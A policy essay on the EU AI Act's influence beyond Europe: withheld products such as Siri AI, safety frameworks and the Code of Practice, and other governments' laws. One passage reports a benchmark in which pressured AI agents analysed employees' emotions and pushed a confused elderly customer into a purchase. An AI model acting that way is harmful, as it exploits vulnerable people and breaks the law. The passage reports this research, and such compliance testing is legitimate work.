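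Google had a better position during these proceedings than the Commission offered Apple. Gemini could keep its special access to Android for at least 13 months or so, from January 2026 until February 2027 at the earliest, while the Commission and Google settled the terms of everyone else's access. Apple had asked for 18 months in advance and received none.

Releasing Siri AI might have been the better choice for Apple, but it would have risked an investigation and a fine, because the Commission had already told Apple that the plan was illegal. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper that it finds has broken the Act, while a decision that specifies what a gatekeeper must do, like the Android one, carries no fine by itself.

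#### What Apple risks by waiting

Europe accounted for nearly 27% of Apple's sales in its most recent financial year, according to PYMNTS, citing Reuters. Apple doesn't publish a figure for the EU, and its accounts include India, the Middle East and Africa under "Europe", so the EU's share must be lower. Even at 27%, the maximum fine of 10% of worldwide turnover would equal more than a third of a year's sales in the region.

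Apple puts only a small part of its EU sales at risk by holding back Siri AI. It still sells iPhones there, and loses money only if the missing assistant leads people to buy a competitor's phone or keep their old one longer. Holding back Siri AI costs Apple even less than delaying a model costs its developer, because Apple doesn't charge separately for the feature.

Apple may hold back more products from the EU as it builds more of them around the assistant. In October 2026 it announced HomeView, a home tablet with a speaker, and mobiFlip's *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU* reports that the company is not selling it in the EU. It isn't clear whether Apple ever will.

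#### The position in December 2026

*EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen of the Commission and Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, discussed the matter by video on 30 June. Apple had accused regulators that month of refusing to engage constructively, but by October it described its own work with the EU as constructive. Apple and the Commission reached no agreement that autumn.

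Siri AI came out on iPhones outside the EU on 14 September. In early December it was still missing from iPhones, iPads and Watches in the EU, and Apple had given no release date, according to Actualidad iPhone's *Siri AI*. Spaniards could use it in Spanish on a Mac. Mark Gurman, a journalist who covers Apple, thought February 2027 was the earliest likely date for European iPhones, based on the five-month wait for Apple Intelligence. mobiFlip's guess, in *Apple und Siri AI in der EU*, was spring 2027.

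If the two sides agree, the changes will probably apply only in Europe. Apple designed Trusted System Agent for devices in the EU and did not offer rival assistants similar access in other countries.

### Why the companies held products back

Companies usually say the law left them no choice. Critics suspect they withhold products to put pressure on regulators, or blame the EU for delays when the products aren't ready. Bill Echikson, a technology-policy researcher whom Burke quotes, thought uncertainty about fines was the main cause but that companies might also be making a political point.

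Legal necessity explains some cases better than others. Google had planned to launch Bard in the EU but postponed it when Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked for documents. Meta delayed its training after telling users when it would start. Neither company would have chosen to publicly reverse its plans, so the regulator's intervention is the best explanation for both delays. For Siri AI, the strongest evidence of a legal cause is that Apple withheld the assistant from Europeans on some devices but offered it on their Macs. Apple had no reason to do that if it only wanted to punish Europeans or hide an unfinished product.

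But the law rarely left the company with only one option. Meta could have asked people for consent before training on their posts, and Apple could have delayed Siri AI worldwide until rival assistants could have the same access. Each company rejected its alternative to avoid losing data, time or an advantage over competitors. "Necessity" here means that the law had made the company's preferred plan illegal or risky.

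Gurman believes Apple is using the missing assistant to pressure the Commission, in the hope that frustrated iPhone owners will blame Brussels and demand looser rules. Joswiak denied this, telling The Verge that the delay was not an effort "to be punitive", Gadget Hacks reports.

Apple tried to turn customers against the regulator by publicly calling the Commission's reading of the law "extreme" and blaming that reading for the missing features. This shows that Apple wanted to benefit politically from the delay, but not that it caused the delay for that purpose, because a company with a real legal problem would have the same reason to complain.

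A better test is whether the company offered everything it lawfully could. Meta did badly on this in 2024, when it made the launch of its assistant depend on training data that it later managed without. mobiFlip similarly argues that Apple could have released Siri AI in Europe without the disputed features. Google has often launched Gemini in Europe with some features missing. Apple could reply that an assistant that can't read messages or act in apps is hardly better than the old Siri. Holding the product back for that reason is a reasonable commercial decision, but it also lets Apple use the whole product as leverage.

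The pressure had achieved little by December 2026. The Commission had refused Apple's request for an exemption and, a month later, imposed similar duties on Google. Gurman himself doubts that people care enough about Siri AI to complain to their governments.

There is also plenty of evidence that Siri AI was unfinished. Apple first promised an assistant with these abilities in June 2024 and advertised it on television before it worked. It postponed the assistant everywhere in March 2025 and later agreed to pay $250 million to settle an American lawsuit over the advertising. Lautier's *Fiasco Siri* notes that the version released in September 2026 was still labelled a beta, or test version, in the United States. Although South Korea has no Digital Markets Act, Korean speakers waited until October 2026 for abilities that Apple had led them to expect in April 2025, according to Lautier's *Siri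 sur iPhone 16*.

*Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet* reports that the assistant still didn't work in German in early November. That can explain why Apple was in no hurry to release it in Germany, but not why iPhone owners in Ireland couldn't use it, since it worked in English and was already available on Macs there.

A combination of these explanations probably accounts for the Siri AI delay. The Digital Markets Act stopped the launch Apple wanted. Because the assistant was late, incomplete and still in testing, Apple lost little by waiting, and it could use the delay to argue for a change in the rules. Apple will find it harder to keep delaying once the assistant works well in the main European languages and people choose phones because of it.

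Google's search products and Muse are harder to judge because neither Google nor Meta has publicly given a detailed reason for holding them back. A week before Muse's British launch, Reuters reported that Meta's staff had seen it make mistakes, such as sending someone a message with random bank balances. The Paypers says most of the problems seem to have come from a bug that Meta has since fixed. A company might well release a product with problems like these in a few countries at a time, whatever their laws.

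### Which cases concern a model

Most of these products are features built on models that Europeans could use in other ways. Siri AI, the clearest example, runs on Google's Gemini models, according to Clubic, and Google offers its own Gemini assistant in the EU. The dispute is about what an assistant may do on an iPhone, so Apple could concede every point without anyone retraining a model.

| Case | Wait in the EU | What changed on arrival | Did users elsewhere get the change? | Model or feature |
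|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's training on European posts | 11 months | Easier objection, longer notice, more filtering | Not in the US or Australia | Training data for models |
| Meta AI | About 18 months | Text only at first | No | Feature |
| Llama 3.2 image models and Llama 4 | No end date in the terms | No European version | Not applicable | Models |
| Muse | No launch announced | Not known | Not known | Feature |
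| Bard | Nearly 4 months | More privacy information and changed controls | Unclear | Feature |
| Gemini Pro in Bard | 8 weeks | None announced | Not applicable | Model |
| AI Overviews | 10 months | No major change known | Not applicable | Feature |
| AI Mode | Nearly 5 months | No major change known | Not applicable | Feature |
| Apple Intelligence | 5 months on iPhones and iPads | More languages | Yes | Feature |
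| Siri AI | Still missing from iPhones, iPads and Watches in December 2026 | Not known | Apple's proposal covered only the EU | Feature |

The feature cases confirm that companies can vary the features they build around a model by region, and even between two devices in the same house. They don't show whether a company can offer a different model in each region, because none of them required one.

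Meta's training pause comes closer to a Brussels effect, since it affected what went into the model. But Meta could leave out the posts of Europeans who objected and still train one model for everyone, so the European rule did not protect Brazilians' posts.

Google did delay a model, Gemini Pro, but only briefly, and it announced no European version when the delay ended. The delay shows that a company can run an old model in one region and a new one in another for a few weeks, but it did not require Google to do a second training run.

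The Llama restrictions are the best evidence on divisibility, although neither Llama 3.2 nor Llama 4 was the most capable model of its time. Meta made the image models in Llama 3.2 by adding image-processing parts to text models it had already trained, without changing the text models' weights. It could therefore easily split the product, offering Europeans only the text models and everyone else the image models as well.

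Meta trained Llama 4 on text and images together from the start, so it could no longer take out the image-processing part and give Europeans the rest without a separate training run. It excluded European companies from the entire model rather than making one model that satisfied European regulators and releasing it everywhere. Non-divisibility alone was therefore not enough to produce a Brussels effect.

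Meta lost few paying customers by withholding Llama models from the EU, because it gave the weights away, though it lost some influence among European programmers. A developer that sells access to its models would lose revenue from every European business it turned away, so it would have a stronger reason to train a model it could sell there.

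## Whether EU rules have changed what developers do outside Europe

When a developer withholds a product from the EU, European rules change nothing for its customers elsewhere. Under a de facto Brussels effect, a customer in Brazil would get a better-tested or more restricted model because of a law that doesn't protect Brazilians. The customer probably wouldn't know it, so the effect is harder to spot than a withheld product. Siegmann and Anderljung predicted where this would happen before the EU had agreed any rules for frontier models.

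### The 2022 forecast

Siegmann and Anderljung worked from the Commission's first draft of the AI Act, which regulated AI only by its use. They expected a de facto effect mainly for high-risk systems, an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market. Medical devices were among the cases they were most confident about, because manufacturers tend to sell one device worldwide and might have to repeat expensive clinical studies if they changed it. They were less sure about software for managing workers. They doubted that the rules on credit scoring or government systems would spread, because companies already adapt those products to each country.

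They thought a Brussels effect was likely for some "foundation models", an older name for general-purpose models, depending on whether the final Act covered these models, how large the market for high-risk uses became, and whether compliance meant changing a model's training. They also said a developer might comply because the law required it, because a customer building a hiring tool demanded it in a contract, or because the developer wanted a reputation for safety or wanted to sell its own model for a high-risk use.

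All these cases concerned the duties for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality and accuracy, not the separate duties that lawmakers later imposed on general-purpose models. Demand from customers with high-risk products has had little chance to develop, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until at least December 2027.

The forecast about training hasn't come true so far. Siegmann and Anderljung expected developers to keep a single version where compliance would require splitting the model early in development. But the Act mostly requires testing, documentation and security work for frontier models, which developers do once for all markets anyway. The prediction that some foundation models would show a Brussels effect may still be right for a different reason, if developers now do anything they weren't already doing.

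### Safety documents and the Code of Practice

A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a developer tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. The Code of Practice requires one from signatories with systemic-risk models. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared company frameworks with the Code and listed the versions then in force. OpenAI's dated from 15 April 2025 and Anthropic's from 14 May, both before the Commission published the Code on 10 July. Meta's followed on 14 July, xAI's on 20 August and Google DeepMind's on 22 September. All except xAI's had version numbers showing that they revised an earlier framework.

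These dates don't rule out European influence, because drafts of the Code had been circulating since November 2024. But Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, before the EU had agreed its rules for general-purpose models. Meta updated its framework four days after the Code came out and then refused to sign it.

Other evidence also suggests that much of the Code described existing practice. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) matched companies' existing practices to the Code's safety measures in the month the Code was published. PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance* describes the frameworks that the Code requires as building on existing company policies. When it signed, Anthropic said it had long championed the Code's principles. That statement is weaker evidence than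 the dates when companies adopted their policies, because a company has an obvious reason to present a new legal duty as something it always believed in.

#### Whether the documents apply worldwide

Anthropic says on its page about voluntary commitments that it uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, "and other regulatory requirements". The framework also covers how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. Its separate Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and may go beyond what the law requires or differ from it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with the California law, in December 2025.

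Anthropic doesn't describe either document as limited to models it releases in Europe, so a Brazilian customer gets a model that has been through the same risk assessment as a German customer's. But the law Anthropic names is California's. The "other regulatory requirements" may well include the AI Act, in which case one document addresses both laws, and an outsider can't tell which law led the company to write a particular paragraph.

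Researchers disagree about how far the Code reaches in practice, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the two positions. Christoph (2026) argues that AI compliance is easier to divide between markets than privacy compliance was. To meet the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process data, and had no reason to keep a weaker set for other countries. With AI, they can sell the same model everywhere but provide full documentation in Europe and the minimum elsewhere. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because the EU may eventually require safeguards that change the model itself. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the Code's safety measures already apply to the model as a whole, so signatories will follow them worldwide to avoid the cost of customising models for each market.

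Christoph probably overstates how uniformly companies applied the GDPR, since many websites track Americans more than Europeans. But the argument about paperwork is sound, because signatories send their model reports to the AI Office, and a regulator in Brasília has no right under EU law to see them. Iradukunda is right about the testing, which concerns the shared weights, so people outside Europe can benefit from European tests even though they can't read the results.

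#### Whether the Code added anything

The change that most suggests EU influence came from Google DeepMind. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to the risks its framework tracks, about ten weeks after the Commission published the Code, which requires signatories to assess that risk. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the risks tracked in its own framework that April, so Google wasn't simply following the industry. Google attributed the addition to its own research, which may be true, but the Code could still have influenced the timing or the decision to make manipulation a formal category. The framework covers Google's models wherever it sells them, so a change prompted by the Code would be a small de facto Brussels effect.

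The Code has also influenced a template that other developers can use. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for a hypothetical developer, drawing mainly on the Code's safety chapter and secondarily on existing company policies. A start-up with no European customers could copy the template because it is useful, so EU rules could spread abroad to companies that don't need access to the European market.

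The summary of training data is easier to trace to EU law, because the Commission supplies a template for it. Tech Policy Press' *How big AI developers are skirting a mandate for training data transparency* notes that the summary could help rightsholders check whether developers respect their wishes and privacy regulators look for sensitive data. The article also argues that the largest developers are avoiding the duty to publish it. So developers have been slow to produce the summary even inside the EU.

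### Companies that cite the AI Act

The Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity, looked for the Act's influence in a much larger group of businesses. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that 47% of the companies citing the Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU. The foundation calls this a Brussels effect that is "not yet broad-based" but is "visible" and "significant".

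The 47% represents few companies. Of the 2,973 companies the foundation examined, about 386 (13%) had a formal framework for governing their use of AI, and about 205 of those (53%) cited the Act. If 47% of those citing the Act were based outside the EU, that is about 96 companies, or 3% of the sample. American companies made up 35% of the non-EU group, or about 34.

The 47% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 2,973 companies are based outside the EU. If 80% were, for example, about 4% of non-EU companies would cite the Act, compared with about 18% of EU companies. EU companies would then be more than four times as likely to mention the law, even though the 47% sounds like evidence of worldwide reach.

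Hajdari writes that the non-EU companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but the Act can apply to a company wherever it is based. A New York bank that uses AI to assess customers in Paris may cite the Act simply because it has to comply. In *EU AI Act*, the legal scholar Graham Greenleaf treats this kind of extraterritorial duty separately from the other ways EU standards spread. Any evidence of a de facto effect would have to come from what the bank does for its customers in New York.

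A company can also mention a law without changing anything. Its lawyers may list the Act as a business risk, or a consultant may have supplied the wording. According to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*, the data are companies' own accounts, taken from public disclosures and survey answers. Even by those accounts, practice lags well behind policy. Thomson Reuters reports that 72% of the companies conduct no assessment of AI's impact. Only 12.4% have a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those haven't worked out how to do it.

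One finding supports the foundation's view. Non-EU companies that cite the Act do better than EU companies on basics such as board oversight and openness about data. But companies that can afford large compliance departments are likely both to mention foreign laws and to have better oversight, even if the laws had no effect. To show an effect, researchers would have to follow the same companies from before the Act, as Frankenreiter did with privacy policies, and compare how each treats its European and other customers.

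*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a Brussels Times opinion article based on the foundation's figures, predicts that global companies will find separate AI governance systems too complex and risky. But it also says that some American companies responded to earlier EU technology laws by redesigning only their European services, and that influence is not the same as impact.

Most of the companies in the data use AI rather than develop frontier models. The foundation says that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have aligned themselves with parts of the Code to keep access to the European market, but that motive explains only what they do in Europe.

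### Whether models follow EU law by default

EU rules would spread further if developers trained their models to follow them. A model trained this way would refuse a manager in Ohio who asked it to rate employees' moods from their emails, although the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work doesn't apply there.

The research foundation Aithos tested this in 2026 with a tool called LARA. *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance* describes ten simulated workplaces, each based on a different provision of the GDPR or the AI Act. The model under test acts as an agent with tools such as email and customer records, and it can't follow its instructions without breaking the law. A second AI system plays the user and applies pressure. Three AI judges then read the conversation alongside the legal text and decide whether the model complied. Human experts, including lawyers, reviewed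 the verdicts and agreed with 96.7% of them.

Across more than 3,000 runs with 12 models, average compliance ranged from 7% to 54%, with Claude Opus 4.7 scoring highest. Mistral, the only European developer tested, scored 12%, so being based in the EU evidently doesn't make a developer's model follow EU law. In scenarios based on practices the AI Act bans outright, models broke the law in 80% of runs. Every model agreed to analyse employees' emotional states and pressed a confused elderly customer to buy an upgrade. Claude suggested that the customer's daughter could pay for it. MolTrust (2026), a company blog, reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, had reached 63% by 8 June.

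These percentages don't estimate how often agents break the law in ordinary use. Aithos designed the scenarios so that the agent had to break the law to reach its goal, and never told it to obey the law. Aithos also let the simulated user read the agent's private reasoning to pressure it more effectively. A business might get much better results by telling its agent to follow EU law, and Aithos plans to test that.

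The results show that developers haven't reliably trained EU prohibitions into their models, but EU law doesn't clearly require them to. Aithos says that the organisation providing or deploying an agent, not the company that made the underlying model, is liable for the agent's actions. Another version of *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance* says that developers have no real legal need to make their models comply. Low scores are therefore weak evidence of whether developers follow the duties that do apply to them, such as evaluating models and protecting their weights.

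Developers might not be able to comply fully even if they wanted to. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a company's basic task is to list everything its agent can do, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The same model can be lawful when summarising a shop's sales but unlawful when scoring its staff.

High scores wouldn't prove a Brussels effect either. A model may refuse to exploit a confused pensioner because its developer thinks that is wrong, or because consumer law forbids it in many countries. It would help to run each scenario twice, changing only the location, and to choose conduct that is illegal in France but legal in Texas. If the model refused in both places, it would be applying the European rule outside Europe. If it refused only in France, the developer would have a single set of weights that behaves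 differently by location, without a second training run or a filter. Aithos has published no such comparison.

### American laws and other explanations

Developers may have adopted safety frameworks for several reasons besides the Code. Leading AI companies made the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and 20 companies have signed them. American states then began to pass their own laws. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which has a similar purpose, became law in December 2025.

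*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares six state laws and bills with the Code's safety chapter, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine would have developers write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks. Nearly all include security measures, and many require incident reports. CSIS found that the bills that passed were the modest ones, which mirrored what companies were already doing. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely.

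Companies seem to have influenced legislators as well as being influenced by them, which makes it hard to credit Brussels with the result. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, describes the Californian and New York laws as broadly consistent with President Biden's earlier approach. CSIS likewise traces the American use of computing thresholds to Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The EU and California may both be drawing on ideas that were already common among developers and officials.

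California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026, so publishing one there no longer counts as a de facto effect of EU rules. The EU's duties began five months earlier, but the Commission couldn't yet enforce them, and for most of those five months developers knew that the Californian law was coming.

Developers would do some of this work without any law. Theft of a model's weights would badly damage their business, so they have a strong reason to guard them. Large customers may ask for evidence of testing before they buy, and a developer could lose those customers after a serious accident.

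A practice that only EU law requires is better evidence of European influence than one that appears in every framework.

| Practice | Other likely causes | Value as evidence of EU influence outside Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a safety framework; assessing and reducing risks | Seoul commitments, state laws, earlier company policy | Low |
| Protecting the weights | Seoul commitments, state laws, fear of theft | Low |
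| Reporting serious incidents | State laws | Low |
| Assessing large-scale manipulation | The developer's own research; the American state laws focus on other risks | Moderate |
| Full risk assessment of models below California's threshold | Company policy | Moderate |
| Training-data summary in the Commission's format | Hardly any | High, but many summaries are missing or thin |

The gap between the EU and SB 53 thresholds can help test whether EU law changed what developers do. Schwab and colleagues note that SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the main EU threshold. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations therefore falls under the EU's systemic-risk rules but not under SB 53. If a developer gave such models a full assessment only after August 2025, and only when it planned to sell them in Europe, EU law would be the likely cause. If a developer instead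 tested models it withheld from the EU just as thoroughly, it would either be following a different rule or have adopted the EU rule as its standard practice.

Changes in the law would be more informative still. The Trump administration wants a federal law that overrides state laws on AI. If Congress passed one with weaker duties and developers kept up their assessments, California's law could no longer explain why. Developers might still be following their own policies, so it would also matter whether they kept the parts that only the EU requires. Internal records could settle some cases by showing when and why a company added a test. The Commission can demand documents to check compliance, but it has no particular reason to ask whether Americans benefit, and companies have little reason to publish the answer.

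On current evidence, EU rules have probably reinforced practices that leading developers had already adopted, and may have added a few items to their lists of risks. Nobody has shown that the rules made a developer sell a substantially different frontier model outside Europe.

### Few governments have copied the Act

Other governments could extend the reach of EU rules by copying them into their own laws. Siegmann and Anderljung thought this was likely for parts of the AI Act, especially in countries that trade heavily with the EU. They thought China was more likely than the US federal government to borrow from the Act, and that California might do so.

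Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty "middle powers", which they define as jurisdictions without a frontier developer of their own. Their sample includes the EU, and the data run to 30 July 2026. The survey covers risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting, and sixteen of the twenty have provisions in at least three of these areas. But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The duties they do impose fall mostly on businesses that use AI or offer it to the public.

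Anda Bologa reached a similar conclusion about the Act as a whole in an earlier study for CEPA. She found two laws in Peru that echo it, and stalled bills in Canada and Brazil. South Korea's AI law uses some of the same language about risk, but it requires no heavy checks before launch and caps fines at about €21,000. Norway is adopting the Act, but as an EEA member it adopts much of the EU's market law anyway. Britain, Japan, Singapore and Switzerland have chosen lighter approaches.

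Bologa cites the Act's complexity and the cost of complying before launch as reasons for other governments' lack of interest in copying it. She adds that a serious AI accident could change their minds, since the EU has a finished text to offer them. Kenya and Nigeria are already drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in Schwab and colleagues' sample, so more countries may end up imitating the Act.

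California only partly fits Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast. The state passed a law that resembles the Code, but the law's thresholds are American in origin and company practice influenced it, so it is doubtful that the EU was the main model. Siegmann and Anderljung also expected companies bound by state rules to lobby for a national law, which has begun to happen. When Anthropic published its compliance plan for California, it also called for a federal standard that would apply only to the largest developers. This resembles the lobbying Bradford describes, except that it began with a Californian rule rather than an EU one.

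### Three views of the Act's influence

Alex Engler argued in the 2022 Brookings analysis that the Act would have a limited Brussels effect. He expected the effect to be clearest for AI inside products such as machinery and medical devices, though international standards bodies, foreign companies and other governments would help write the detailed rules there too. For software, he expected companies to extend only the cheap parts of compliance beyond Europe. A firm that builds hiring systems might log their performance everywhere, because it would already have to build the logging tools for Europe, but it would be less likely to pay for human oversight outside the EU.

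Engler wrote before the Act had rules for frontier models, but his distinction between cheap and expensive compliance still applies well to them. He may have underestimated how much of a frontier model's safety work would be shared between markets, because his examples were more ordinary software.

*The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) warned that countries that copied the Act could end up with weak protection for rights while believing they had adopted a European gold standard. The Act follows the EU's product-safety laws, which treat risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. That works for a machine that might injure its operator, but less well for fundamental rights, because some violations are hard to measure and others consist of many small acts that each seem harmless. The Act also leaves developers and private standards bodies to turn broad legal principles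 into technical requirements. Almada and Radu feared that the EU's efforts to align a separate human rights treaty on AI with the Act would make these problems harder to correct.

The argument is stronger for hiring software than for frontier models. The Act's duties for the most capable models partly concern disasters such as biological attacks. A product-safety approach suits these risks better, although estimates of their likelihood are still very uncertain. A country with no rules might also gain from an imperfect law, and could add stronger protection for rights. Almada and Radu would reply that governments seldom return to a subject once they think they have dealt with it. So far, few countries have copied the Act, which limits the damage. In *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, Almada later described the EU's approach as neither unavoidable nor a gold standard for others.

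The concern also applies to companies. A developer could use its European safety report to reassure customers in countries without a regulator, even though the developer chose the tests itself and the Commission had never examined them.

Crum questions whether one jurisdiction will set the standard. He uses the theory of experimentalist governance, in which governments facing the same uncertain problem try different rules, watch each other's results and copy what works. On this view, the AI Act is one experiment among several, and the EU will learn as much from others as they learn from it. He argues that AI differs from earlier cases such as privacy because its risks are less well understood, companies may welcome regulation that helps people trust their products, and the market may not stay in the hands of a few large firms.

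CSIS's comparison supports much of Crum's theory. Legislators in California, New York and the EU have chosen similar basic duties but disagree about which models and risks to cover. But the theory gives less weight to the EU's power to fine an American developer, which no California law can remove. Crum's point about market concentration is also weaker for frontier models, which only a few companies can afford to build.

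Almost any pattern of partial borrowing would fit the idea of mutual learning, so the theory needs a more demanding test. Illinois offers one, because in 2026 it approved a law requiring frontier developers to have outside audits. California and New York had considered and dropped that requirement, and the AI Act doesn't generally include it. If the EU adopted it after seeing how the Illinois audits worked, Crum would have good evidence that US states also influence EU rules.
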